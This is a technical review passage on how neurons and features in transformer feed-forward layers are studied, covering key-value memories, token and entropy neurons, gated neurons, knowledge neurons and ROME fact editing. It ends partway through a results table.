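# Neurons and features in transformer feed-forward layers: what they compute and how they are reverse-engineered

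## What is a feed-forward layer, and what are neurons, directions and features?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all large language models. It takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and represents each token as a vector, which is a list of numbers. Two kinds of layer update these vectors step by step, and the model then predicts the next token from the last token's vector. Attention layers move information between tokens, while feed-forward layers, also called multilayer perceptrons or MLPs, transform each token's vector separately.

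Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what algorithms a trained network runs. They have had far more trouble with feed-forward layers than with attention, which matters because feed-forward layers contain most of the network's parameters. In a standard model whose vectors have d entries, each layer has 4d² parameters for attention and 8d² for the feed-forward part, so the feed-forward part has two-thirds of the total (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020, *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*).

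### The layer equations

A GPT-style model turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. The vector passes through a stack of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by a feed-forward layer. An unembedding matrix then converts the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities.

Layers do not replace the vector they receive. They add to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, call the running total the residual stream: at any depth it equals the embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. In the field's usual terms, a layer "reads" from the stream by multiplying it by a matrix and "writes" by adding a vector back. (Real models also normalise the vector before each read. Most of that step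 folds into the neighbouring weights, so the equations here leave it out.)

The classic feed-forward layer is

MLP(x) = W_out · σ(W_in · x + b_in) + b_out

Here x is one token's residual stream vector. W_in maps it to a longer vector, typically four times as long, and b_in adds a constant to each entry. The nonlinearity σ acts on each entry separately, and W_out, the down projection, maps the result back to the original length. The simplest σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. GELU is a similar but smooth function. Without σ, the two matrices would combine into one, and the layer could compute only a linear map plus a constant.

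The entries of the hidden vector h = σ(W_in · x + b_in) are the neurons. Each neuron has its own input weights (a row of W_in), its own bias and its own output vector (a column of W_out, written w below), so the same layer is also a sum:

MLP(x) = h₁w₁ + h₂w₂ + … + hₙwₙ + b_out

Each neuron adds one fixed vector to the layer's output, scaled by how active the neuron is. Almost all attempts to explain feed-forward layers neuron by neuron start from this description. The model that Geva and colleagues examined had 4,096 neurons in each of its 16 layers, or 65,536 in total, which is small by current standards.

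Most current models use a gated version. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, replaced the first matrix with two and multiplied their results entry by entry (⊙):

MLP(x) = W_out · (σ(W_gate · x) ⊙ (W_up · x))

Shazeer cut the hidden width by a third, from 3,072 neurons to 2,048, to offset the parameters added by the third matrix. In the variant called SwiGLU, σ is the Swish function, z times the sigmoid of z. After full pre-training, SwiGLU lowered the log-perplexity on held-out text (a measure of prediction error) from 1.677 to 1.636. Shazeer had no explanation for the gain and attributed it to "divine benevolence". PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all use SwiGLU (*Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?*, 2026).

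A gated layer's output is still a sum over neurons, but each neuron can now either add or subtract a multiple of its output vector. An ungated ReLU neuron can't subtract, because its activation is never negative. For example, with gate weights (1, 0), up weights (0, −1) and a ReLU gate, the input (1, 0.5) gives an activation of 1 × −0.5 = −0.5, so the gated neuron subtracts half its output vector from the residual stream.

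### A layer small enough to work by hand

Take a residual stream with two entries and an ungated ReLU layer with three neurons and no output bias.

| Neuron | Input weights | Bias | Output vector | Activation at (1, 0.5) | Activation at (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 0 | (0, 1) | 1 | 0 |
| B | (−1, 1) | 0 | (2, 0) | 0 | 1 |
| C | (1, 1) | −1 | (1, −1) | 0.5 | 0 |

For the input (1, 0.5), neuron A computes 1 × 1 + 0 × 0.5 = 1. Neuron B computes −1 + 0.5 = −0.5, which ReLU turns into zero. Neuron C computes 1 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.5. The layer's output is therefore 1 × (0, 1) + 0.5 × (1, −1) = (0.5, 0.5), and the residual stream after the layer is (1.5, 1).

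For the input (0, 1), A and C both have activation 0, with C exactly at its threshold. Only B is active, with activation 1, and the output is (2, 0).

Whenever A and C are on and B is off, the layer computes one fixed formula, (x₁ + x₂ − 1, 1 − x₂). A different on/off pattern gives a different formula, which is why a layer can be described as a set of switches.

### Neuron, direction, feature

A neuron is one coordinate of the hidden vector, while a direction is any vector in an activation space. In the toy layer's hidden space, neuron A is the direction (1, 0, 0). The vector (1, 0, 1) is also a direction, although it doesn't correspond to a single neuron. The hidden vector (1, 0, 0.5) has a dot product of 1.5 with (1, 0, 1). The residual stream also has directions, including the three output vectors in the table.

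"Feature" concerns meaning, and nobody has a definition that satisfies everyone. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, define it as a scalar function of the input and hold that features correspond to directions, often to single neurons. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, try out three definitions:

- Any function of the input. This is too loose, since "cat plus car" would count as a feature on a par with "cat".
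- A property that humans understand. This is too narrow: if the protein model AlphaFold picked up a chemical structure unknown to science, that should count.
- A property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They work with this one, while conceding that it is slightly circular.

In practice, researchers use "feature" to mean a property of the input that the model represents. In dictionary learning, the word means a direction that a second network has learned, together with that direction's activation.

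The idea that networks store features as directions is a hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, if two features with directions d₁ and d₂ are present with strengths s₁ and s₂, the activation vector is s₁d₁ + s₂d₂. Only this sum is linear; each feature's strength can be a very complicated function of the text. Some of the evidence comes from word embeddings, where the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" is near the vector for "queen". Another argument is that a neuron starts by taking a dot product with its input, so it can detect a linearly stored feature in a single step, while a feature stored in any other format would take more layers to recover.

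Features need not line up with individual neurons. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more features in a space than the space has dimensions.

### Why the hidden activations form a privileged basis

A basis is privileged when something in the architecture singles out its coordinates. The residual stream has no privileged basis, at least in theory, because only linear operations write to it and read from it. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the argument, which applies to any such vector. If we multiply everything that enters the stream by an invertible matrix M, and every matrix that reads from the stream by M⁻¹, the numbers in the stream change but the model's predictions stay the same. There is therefore no reason to expect any particular coordinate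 of the stream to mean anything.

The same trick fails on the hidden activations because σ acts on each coordinate separately. For example, ReLU turns the pre-activations (1, −1) into (1, 0), and a 45-degree rotation then gives about (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives about (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged. Because the result depends on the order, no change to W_out can undo a rotation of the pre-activations for every input.

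Individual coordinates of the layer's output, like those of the residual stream, have no special status, because W_out mixes the neurons together (in the toy layer both B and C write to the first coordinate) and no nonlinearity acts on each coordinate before the output is added to the stream. So it matters which vector researchers take "neurons" from. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of units that could explain subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B. The sets built from hidden activations were about 100 times smaller than those built from coordinates of the layer's output, which earlier comparisons had used.

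A privileged basis makes features more likely to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will. Some coordinates of the residual stream also stand out in trained models, although in theory it has no privileged basis. Anthropic's *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* rules out layer normalisation and finite-precision arithmetic as causes and tentatively attributes the effect to Adam, a standard training algorithm that rescales its updates separately for each coordinate.

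### Basic measuring tools

**Ablation** means overwriting an activation and seeing what changes. In the toy layer at input (1, 0.5), setting A to zero moves the output from (0.5, 0.5) to (0.5, −0.5). Mean ablation instead sets the neuron to its average over a dataset. If the two inputs in the table are the whole dataset, A's average is 0.5 and the output becomes (0.5, 0). Researchers often prefer the mean because a zero can put the network in a state it never reaches on real text. But mean ablation can also activate an inactive neuron. B is inactive at (1, 0.5), and mean ablation sets it to 0.5, which adds (1, 0) to the output.

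Ablating neurons one at a time takes a separate run of the model for each. **Attribution** estimates all the effects at once. In its basic form, it multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of some output score, which is how fast the score would change if the activation rose slightly. Suppose the score is the second coordinate of the toy output at (1, 0.5). The attributions are 1 × 1 = 1 for A, 0 × 0 = 0 for B and 0.5 × −1 = −0.5 for C. They add up to the score, 0.5, and each equals the drop in the score that zero ablation of that neuron would cause. The match is exact only because the toy output is linear in the activations. In a deep model the later layers are not linear, so the gradient is accurate only for small changes and the estimate can be badly off.

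To measure what an intervention does to a model's predictions as a whole, researchers use the **KL divergence**. For an original distribution P and an altered one Q over next tokens,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(t) · log(P(t) / Q(t)), summed over all tokens t

The divergence is zero when the two distributions agree and grows as Q gives less probability to tokens that are likely under P. If the original model gives two tokens a probability of 0.5 each and the altered model gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is about 0.51 (with natural logarithms). The order of P and Q matters, and swapping them here gives about 0.37.

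The last tool is **reading a vector through the unembedding matrix**, which means multiplying the vector by that matrix to see how it changes the logits. Suppose the toy model's vocabulary is "cat" and "dog", and the unembedding takes the first coordinate as the logit for "cat" and the second as the logit for "dog". Each unit of activation in neuron C, whose output vector is (1, −1), raises the "cat" logit by 1 and lowers the "dog" logit by 1. In a real model, the same multiplication gives a ranked list of the tokens each neuron promotes and suppresses. Apart from normalisation, this is the whole effect on the logits of a neuron in the last feed-forward layer. A neuron in an earlier layer also affects the logits indirectly, because later layers use its output.

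In *interpreting GPT* (2020), the blogger nostalgebraist applied the unembedding to the entire residual stream partway through the model and found that the resulting guesses made intuitive sense. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that this method, called the "logit lens", fails to produce plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. According to the documentation of the *Tuned Lens* software, the representation may rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer, and the unembedding matrix fits only the final layer's representation. The tuned lens therefore learns a correction for each layer, trained to minimise the KL divergence from the model's final prediction.

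### The original aim, and the gap it left

Much of this work follows a research programme that began with image models. *Zoom In*, by Olah and colleagues, proposed studying individual neurons and weights instead of looking for one simple explanation of a whole network. It presented three claims as speculative. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and correspond to directions. The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which are small subgraphs that a person can read as algorithms. For example, one neuron in the vision model InceptionV1 detects cars by combining windows at the top with wheels at the bottom. The third is that similar features and circuits form in different models, though the evidence for this was only anecdotal.

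Their standard of proof was falsifiability, meaning that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict the effect of editing its weights. The toy layer meets this standard. If C's bias is lowered to −2, C should stay off for the input (1, 0.5) and A alone should produce the output (0, 1), which is what happens.

Anthropic's 2021 framework extended this aim to transformers, but only to models with at most two layers and no feed-forward layers. An attention layer is linear once its attention pattern is fixed, so without feed-forward layers Elhage and colleagues could write the whole model as a sum of paths from input tokens to output logits and study each path separately. In this way they found "induction heads", attention components that look up an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token that followed it.

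The expansion can't be carried through a feed-forward layer because the layer contains a nonlinearity, σ. The alternative is the older method of working out what each neuron represents, which requires neurons that a person can understand. The team struggled to form hypotheses about most neurons, although two facts had given reason for optimism: the hidden activations have a privileged basis, and there are four times as many neurons as residual stream dimensions. The exceptions were about 5% of the way through the model, where neurons often responded to clusters of short phrases with similar meanings.

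Feed-forward layers hold two-thirds of the parameters, but failing to understand them left more than that share of the model unexplained, since many attention heads also interact with them. *Softmax Linear Units* the next year called this failure "a major blocker to further progress". It compared the model to a compiled program, in which the parameters are the code and the activations are the variables. A line of code makes little sense to someone who does not know what its variables stand for. In a February 2023 note, Olah still named feed-forward layers as the biggest weakness of the 2021 paper. He and his co-authors had suspected that superposition made these layers hard to understand.

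## What do individual neurons detect, and what do they write?

A year before Anthropic's framework paper, Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as an entry in a memory, with its input weights as the key and its output vector as the value stored under that key.

### Keys and values

A feed-forward layer does almost the same arithmetic as a "neural memory", an earlier network component that matches an input against a list of keys and returns a weighted average of the corresponding values. The layer's output is a weighted sum of values, with the activations as the weights. The only difference is that a neural memory uses a softmax to make its weights add up to one.

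This algebra holds even for a layer with random weights, so it isn't evidence that the keys match anything meaningful. Geva and colleagues therefore tested two conjectures: that each key matches some pattern in the text so far, and that its value favours the tokens that tend to follow that pattern.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (Geva et al., 2021) studied what neurons detect by taking 10 random neurons from each layer of a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles. The researchers computed each neuron's activation on every prefix of every training sentence. For example, "I love dogs" has three prefixes: "I", "I love" and "I love dogs". For each neuron, a graduate student in language processing then read the 25 prefixes with the highest activations, listed every pattern that occurred in at least three of them, and labelled each pattern "shallow" (such as a shared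 last word) or "semantic" (a shared topic).

The students found at least one pattern for each of the 160 neurons, with an average of 3.6 per neuron. Between 65% and 80% of the prefixes fitted a pattern. Shallow patterns dominated layers 1 to 9, where one neuron activated on text ending in "substitutes". Semantic patterns were more common in layers 10 to 16, where one neuron activated on text about television shows. Deleting the last word of a prefix changed the activations less in the upper layers than in the lower ones, which is consistent with this shift from shallow to semantic patterns.

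This is decent evidence about a neuron's strongest activations but no evidence about the rest. Each neuron had one annotator, who saw 25 prefixes from a corpus of over 100 million tokens. The annotators found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, which doesn't fit well with the idea that each key detects one pattern, although some of the patterns overlap. One neuron's two patterns were text ending in "press" and text about the news media.

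The second conjecture had less support. The researchers read each value through the unembedding matrix and checked whether its top token was the one that followed the neuron's strongest trigger. The two almost never matched in layers 1 to 10, but from layer 11 the match rate rose to 3.5%, far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. In one of the best cases, the value's top token is "each", which follows 68% of the neuron's 50 strongest triggers, such as "But when bees and wasps resemble".

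A single key-value entry usually doesn't determine the layer's output either. A typical input activated 10% to 50% of a layer's neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token was not the top token of any of its neurons. The key-value account still became the standard view, and Dai and colleagues relied on it when they looked for "knowledge neurons" that store single facts.

### Output vectors as sets of words

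Requiring a value vector to predict one exact next token may have been too strict. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022) instead looked at the top 30 tokens for each value vector.

Suppose a neuron has activation m and output vector w, and e is a token's row in the unembedding matrix. Adding m·w to the residual stream directly raises that token's logit by m(e · w), which multiplies its probability, before renormalisation, by exp(m(e · w)). Since e · w depends only on the weights, each neuron has one fixed ranking of the whole vocabulary, and the input only sets m, which scales the effect.

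Annotators looked for themes shared by at least four of the 30 tokens. They assigned 55% of the tokens to a theme in the Wikipedia model and 37% in GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model. One GPT-2 neuron's list included "drinks", "coffee", "tea" and "soda". People also find themes in meaningless lists, and annotators assigned 23% and 16% of the tokens to a theme when the lists came from random vectors with the same mean and spread. Readable lists appeared in every layer, including those where the exact-token test had failed. The output of a whole layer was harder to read than that of a single neuron. Leaving out themes such as punctuation and stop words, annotators assigned only 20% and 12% of its top tokens to a theme.

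The lists also predicted the effect of an intervention. The team chose 10 GPT-2 neurons that promote words like "safe" and "thank", and fixed their activations at 3. On prompts that tend to produce toxic text, the share of toxic continuations fell from 58.5% to 30.8%, though general prediction quality got somewhat worse. The choice of neurons mattered a lot, since 10 neurons picked by an automatic toxicity score only lowered the share to 52.7%.

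The 2022 paper also argued that feed-forward layers work mainly by promoting tokens. When a token lost first place in the running prediction, the ten most influential neurons had on average hardly lowered its score, but other tokens had overtaken it. Studies of larger models and of the bottom of the ranked lists soon complicated this claim.

### Dead neurons, token detectors and positional neurons

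In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) recorded only whether each neuron was on or off, which let them study models of up to 66 billion parameters on a single GPU. They used Meta's OPT models, which have ReLU activations, so a neuron that is off has an activation of exactly zero.

In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of neurons stayed at zero over more than 20 million tokens of varied text. These "dead" neurons were all in the first half of the network. Some may respond to patterns too rare to appear in the sample.

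Among the live neurons in those early layers, the team found many token detectors. A neuron counted as a token detector if a group of one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations and each of those tokens activated it at least 95% of the time. The 66-billion-parameter model had 5,351 token detectors, and most responded to variants of a single word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Detectors in different layers mostly covered different tokens, and together they covered more than 10,000.

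Over 80% of the detectors wrote a vector pointing away from their own trigger. For example, the "weather" neuron promotes "patterns" and "conditions", which often come next, and suppresses "weather". This makes sense because the residual stream starts as the embedding of the current token and must end as a prediction of the next one, so at some point information about the current token interferes with the prediction. The 2022 annotators read only the top of each list, where suppressed tokens don't appear.

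A third group of neurons responded to a token's position in the text. Voita and colleagues found them by measuring how well a token's position predicts whether a neuron is on (their mutual information). In the second layer of the smallest model, ten neurons switch on and off at regular intervals, each offset from the others, and together they cover every position. The larger models have no such oscillating neurons. Positional neurons match no pattern in the text, and their output vectors don't seem to favour any meaningful set of words, so the key-value account must be incomplete.

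The 350-million-parameter OPT model had no dead neurons. Unlike the other OPT models, it applies normalisation after each layer instead of before. If this difference explains the lack of dead neurons, findings from one architecture may not apply to another.

### Neurons that recur across models

A neuron type could also be an accident of one training run. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared five GPT-2 models trained on the same data from different random starting weights. For each neuron in one model, they found the neuron in each other model whose activations correlated best with it over 100 million tokens. They then subtracted the best correlation they found after randomly rotating the other model's activations, to remove similarity that doesn't depend on individual neurons.

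In the medium-sized model, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons, or about 1.3%, had an average excess correlation above 0.5. In the small model, about 4% did. The cutoff is arbitrary, but under any strict cutoff, most neurons have no close counterpart in a sister model.

The few neurons that do recur across models are usually easy to interpret. Many respond to a single word, and some to a particular letter, with 18 of the 26 letters covered. Others respond to the previous token, to grammatical features such as plurals and negation, or to topics such as places in Canada. They are usually off and occasionally activate strongly. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) tracked such neurons through training, again in five GPT-2 models, and found that over 80% stayed universal from one checkpoint to the next. Ablating them significantly increased the models' prediction error.

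Gurnee and colleagues also sorted neurons by the shape of their effect on the vocabulary:

- Prediction neurons raise a small, coherent set of tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leave the rest almost unchanged.
- Suppression neurons lower such a set.
- Partition neurons split the whole vocabulary in two, for example raising tokens that begin with a space and lowering the others.

Prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network, but suppression neurons predominate in the last few layers. This late suppression contradicts the 2022 claim. Oddly, a neuron that suppresses years activates far more often when the next token is a year. The team guesses that many neurons make separate, error-prone estimates of whether a year is coming, and that the suppressing ones keep the combined estimate from being too confident.

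Some neurons mainly affect other components. Attention heads often put most of their attention on the first token of the text. That token contributes very little to their output, so a head that does this is effectively off. One neuron in layer 4 of GPT-2 medium increases a particular layer 5 head's attention to the first token, which reduces the head's output.

### Neurons that adjust confidence

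One neuron in the last layer of GPT-2 medium puzzled Gurnee and colleagues. Neurons in that layer can act only on the logits, yet this one's output vector had almost no effect on them. It also had some of the largest weights in the model, even though training penalises large weights.

This happens because the final normalisation step divides the residual stream by the spread of its entries just before the unembedding. Suppose two tokens have logits 2 and 0, so the first has a probability of 0.88. A neuron then doubles the spread by adding a large vector in a direction that the unembedding ignores. The division halves both logits, to 1 and 0, and the probability falls to 0.73. The ranking of the tokens is the same, but the model is less confident. Gurnee's team called such neurons "entropy neurons", after the standard measure of how spread out a distribution is.

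In *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested this mechanism in GPT-2 small. They mean-ablated each neuron twice, once letting the normalisation scale change and once holding it fixed. For 100 random neurons, the two versions had about the same effect. For six entropy neurons, holding the scale fixed removed much of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found that about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no influence on the logits. The entropy neurons write almost entirely into those dimensions, so projecting their output vectors through the unembedding would, on its own, suggest that they do nothing.

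To test an entropy neuron, researchers gave the model passages of 100 tokens repeated twice. During the repeat, the model can copy the earlier text and becomes very confident. When they capped the neuron at its average activation from the first pass, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. On ordinary text, this reduction slightly worsens correct predictions and lessens the penalty for confident mistakes.

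Stolfo and colleagues also described token frequency neurons, which raise or lower each token's logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. One of them, in the 410-million-parameter Pythia model, moves predictions closer to overall token frequencies by suppressing common tokens, which the model on average predicts more often than their frequency warrants.

### What gating changes

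All these results come from models without gating, except for some of the work on entropy neurons. A SwiGLU neuron's activation is Swish(g) × u, where g and u are the dot products of the input with the neuron's gate weights and up weights, respectively.

When the gate is positive, the sign of u determines whether the neuron adds or subtracts its output vector. A neuron that promotes a set of words in one context can therefore suppress the same words just as strongly in another. A slightly negative gate gives the activation the opposite sign from u, but the effect is weaker. For example, Swish(−1) is about −0.27, so with u = 3 the activation is about −0.8.

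Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, classified every neuron in 12 gated models, including Llama, Gemma and Qwen models, by comparing what it reads with what it writes. They measured the cosine similarity between weight vectors, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular directions and −1 for opposite ones, and counted vectors as aligned if it was above 0.5 or below −0.5. For similarities involving the gate weights, only the size matters, because flipping the signs of both the up weights and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged.

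| Class | Up weights and output vector | Gate weights and output vector | Example from the model OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enrichment | same direction | aligned | adds "review" when the stream already favours "review" |
| Conditional enrichment | same direction | unrelated | adds "well" after "Oh" |
| Depletion | opposite | aligned | usually reduces "again" |
| Conditional depletion | opposite | unrelated | adds "these" where the stream favours "nowadays" and lacks "these" |
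| Proportional change | unrelated | aligned | adds "when" if time words are likely and "when" is missing |
| Orthogonal output | unrelated | unrelated | adds "there" where a place word such as "here" fits |

In Llama 3.2 3B, a quarter of all neurons fall into one of the first five classes, rising to half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these are conditional enrichment neurons. All 12 models broadly show enrichment in the early and middle layers and a shift towards depletion at the end. The output direction is rarely identical to the input direction, so an enrichment neuron may add something related, such as "Dublin" when it detects "Ireland". Gerstner and Schütze suggest that models use enrichment to gather facts about a subject early on, but they had not yet run the ablations to check. They picked their six example neurons for readability, and all six are from the last layers.

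For most neurons the gate and up weights are nearly perpendicular, yet in many of the examples both respond to the same concept. Gerstner and Schütze call this double checking. For example, gate weights (1, 0) and up weights (0, 1) are perpendicular, but each has a similarity of about 0.7 to the direction (1, 1). The second set of weights makes the neuron more selective. If both sets were (1, 0), the neuron would be positive for half of all inputs. With the perpendicular weights, it is strongly positive only when both coordinates are positive, which is true for a quarter of inputs.

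In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) use this to interpret gated neurons. When the gate is strongly positive, Swish(g) is close to g, so the activation is close to g × u. Inputs along the sum of the two weight vectors, here (1, 1), produce large positive values, and inputs along their difference produce large negative ones. They therefore count each neuron as two features, one for each sign, with opposite output vectors. In their tests on Gemma 3 4B, the inputs that activated each feature most strongly were fairly consistent in meaning, while inputs drawn from the full range of activations were noticeably less so.

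*The Signs Were Always There* (2026) also suggests that the sign carries information. It recorded only whether each gated neuron was positive or negative for each token in the vocabulary, and still identified concepts from individual neurons.

The weakly negative region of the activation function also matters, although researchers had often treated smooth functions like Swish as if they were ReLU. For example, when the "again" neuron in the table processes the word "once", where "again" is a plausible next word, its gate is slightly negative, its activation changes sign, and it promotes the word it usually removes. *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax* (2025) gives causal evidence for a small group of neurons concentrated in early layers. Clamping only the negative inputs to their activation functions damaged the model's grammar far more than doing the same to random neurons.

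### Which of the older findings hold in gated models?

Neurons that promote tokens, suppress them or adjust confidence also appear in gated models. Stolfo and colleagues found entropy neurons in two such models, LLaMA 2 7B and Gemma 2B. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for small groups of neurons that act together, and found groups with each of these roles. On one prompt, removing two neurons in layer 29 raised the probability of "fractions" from 0.21 to 0.74. Groups can also overlap. In *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features via Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Shafran, Geiger and Geva (2025) found that the days of the week share a core set of neurons, while other neurons distinguish between the days.

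It is more doubtful that gated models erase the current token early. Neurons that remove what they detect are mostly in the early layers of GPT-2 and OPT, but Gerstner and Schütze found them mostly in the late layers of the gated models. The comparison with OPT is imperfect, because Voita and colleagues identified their detectors from activations, while Gerstner and Schütze compared weights. Still, the difference is a reason not to assume that the early layers of a Llama model work like those of OPT. Counts of dead neurons also don't transfer directly to models that use Swish, because Swish is almost never exactly zero.

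Reading output vectors as word lists still works, but the top words miss much of what a vector contains. Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, split a neuron's weight vector into several "vocabulary channels". Their method rotates the vector slightly until a few tokens stand out sharply from the rest of the vocabulary, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then masks those tokens and searches again, for a total of 50 searches.

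To check the channels found in a neuron's gate weights, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model describe each one and write 40 texts that fitted the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron activated significantly more on the fitting texts. In layer 18 of Llama 3.1 8B, 71% of the channels passed, compared with 25% for a random baseline. In Gemma 2 2B, just under half passed, compared with about a fifth for the baseline. Removing one channel from the weights suppressed the matching activations and left the others largely unchanged. A simpler method, which repeatedly took the top tokens from the neuron's original list and masked them, did no better than chance in Gemma.

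## Do particular neurons store particular facts?

If feed-forward layers work like key-value memories, a model might store a fact such as "the capital of Ireland is Dublin" in a few neurons that researchers could find, switch off or rewrite. Dai, Dong and colleagues proposed this in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) and called such neurons "knowledge neurons".

### Knowledge neurons in BERT

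Dai and colleagues studied a version of BERT with 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each. BERT is a model that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They turned each fact into several prompts, such as "The capital of Ireland is ___", and scored every neuron at the blank by how much it contributed to the right answer.

The score uses **integrated gradients**. Basic attribution multiplies a neuron's activation by the gradient at that activation, which fails when the neuron's effect levels off. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 4, and the answer's probability rises by 0.2 per unit of activation up to 2 and then stays flat. The gradient at 4 is zero, so the basic attribution is zero, even though the probability would be 0.4 lower without the neuron. Integrated gradients average the gradient over the whole path from zero to the actual activation w̄:

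Attr = w̄ · ∫₀¹ P′(αw̄) dα

Here P(αw̄) is the probability of the right answer when the neuron's activation is αw̄, and P′ is its gradient. In the example, the average gradient is 0.1 and the score is 4 × 0.1 = 0.4. Dai and colleagues approximated the integral with 20 evenly spaced steps.

For each prompt, they then kept the neurons that scored more than 20% of the highest score. Of these, they kept only the neurons that recurred across most paraphrases of the same fact, which should remove neurons that respond to one particular wording. They first required a neuron to appear in 70% of the prompts, then adjusted this threshold until each relation averaged between two and five neurons per fact.

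Across 27,738 facts, this left an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, mostly in the top layers. The team tuned the threshold to produce a small number, so the count itself is not a discovery. The overlap between facts is more informative. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared 1.23 neurons on average, while facts about different relations shared only 0.09.

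Setting a fact's neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by 29% on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Doing the same to neurons chosen only for high activation had almost no effect. However, the drop is partly built into the scoring, because a neuron's score, as the formula is written, equals how much the answer's probability would fall if that neuron alone were set to zero.

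Tests on new text avoid this problem. For each fact, the team collected web pages that mentioned both the subject and the answer, such as Ireland and Dublin, and blanked out the answer. Across all facts, the neurons averaged an activation of 0.485 on these pages, compared with 0.019 on pages that mentioned only the subject. But on the subject-only pages the team blanked out a random word, so a neuron that responds whenever a city name is expected would show the same difference.

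Dai and colleagues also tried to rewrite facts. They subtracted the old answer's embedding from the neurons' output vectors and added eight times the new answer's embedding. The new answer became the top prediction in 34% of cases, compared with none when they edited random neurons, so the neurons influence the answer but usually don't control it.

### Causal tracing and rank-one editing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, made a similar claim about whole layers instead of single neurons. Their method for locating facts, **causal tracing**, runs the model three times:

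1. In the clean run, GPT-2 XL reads a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", and the researchers record all its activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer "Seattle".
3. In the restored run, they keep the noise but put back a chosen part of the clean activations. The recovery in the probability of "Seattle" measures how much that part matters.

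Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the right answer's probability by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs there recovered up to 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that middle feed-forward layers recall a subject's properties at its last token, and that attention later copies the relevant property to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle layers could store any given fact.

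To test this, they developed Rank-One Model Editing (**ROME**), which changes one fact by editing the down projection W of one layer. ROME treats W as a memory whose keys are whole vectors of hidden activations, so a fact doesn't belong to any one neuron. The edit has three steps:

1. Find the key k, the average hidden activation vector at the subject's last token, using 50 random pieces of text before the subject.
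2. Find the value v, an output vector that makes the model give the new answer. An optimiser searches for it, with a KL penalty for changing what the model predicts after "The Space Needle is a".
3. Change W so that it maps k to v and disturbs other keys as little as possible:

W_new = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k)ᵀk)

The matrix C measures how strong the hidden activations are on Wikipedia text and how they vary together. Multiplying W_new by k gives Wk + (v − Wk) = v, as required.

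The three-neuron layer from the first section shows the effect. At the input (1, 0.5), its hidden vector is k = (1, 0, 0.5) and its output is (0.5, 0.5). Suppose we want the output (1.5, 0.5), and take the matrix C to be the identity. The update adds 0.8 to the first entry of neuron A's output vector and 0.4 to the first entry of neuron C's. The output becomes (1 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.4, 0.5) = (1.5, 0.5). At the input (0, 1), only neuron B is active, and the update doesn't change its output vector, so the output is still (2, 0).

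Meng and colleagues tested the method on CounterFact, a dataset of false facts they wrote for the purpose. An edit succeeds if the model assigns a higher probability to the false answer than to the true one. The edit should also apply to paraphrases without changing the model's answers about similar subjects.

| GPT-2 XL | Prefers the false answer | Also on paraphrases | Still right about similar subjects |
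|---|---|---|---|
| Before editing | 22.2% | 24.7% | 78.1% |
| Knowledge-neuron edit | 28.7% | 28.0% | 72.9% |
| ROME | 100.0% | 96.4% | 75.4% |

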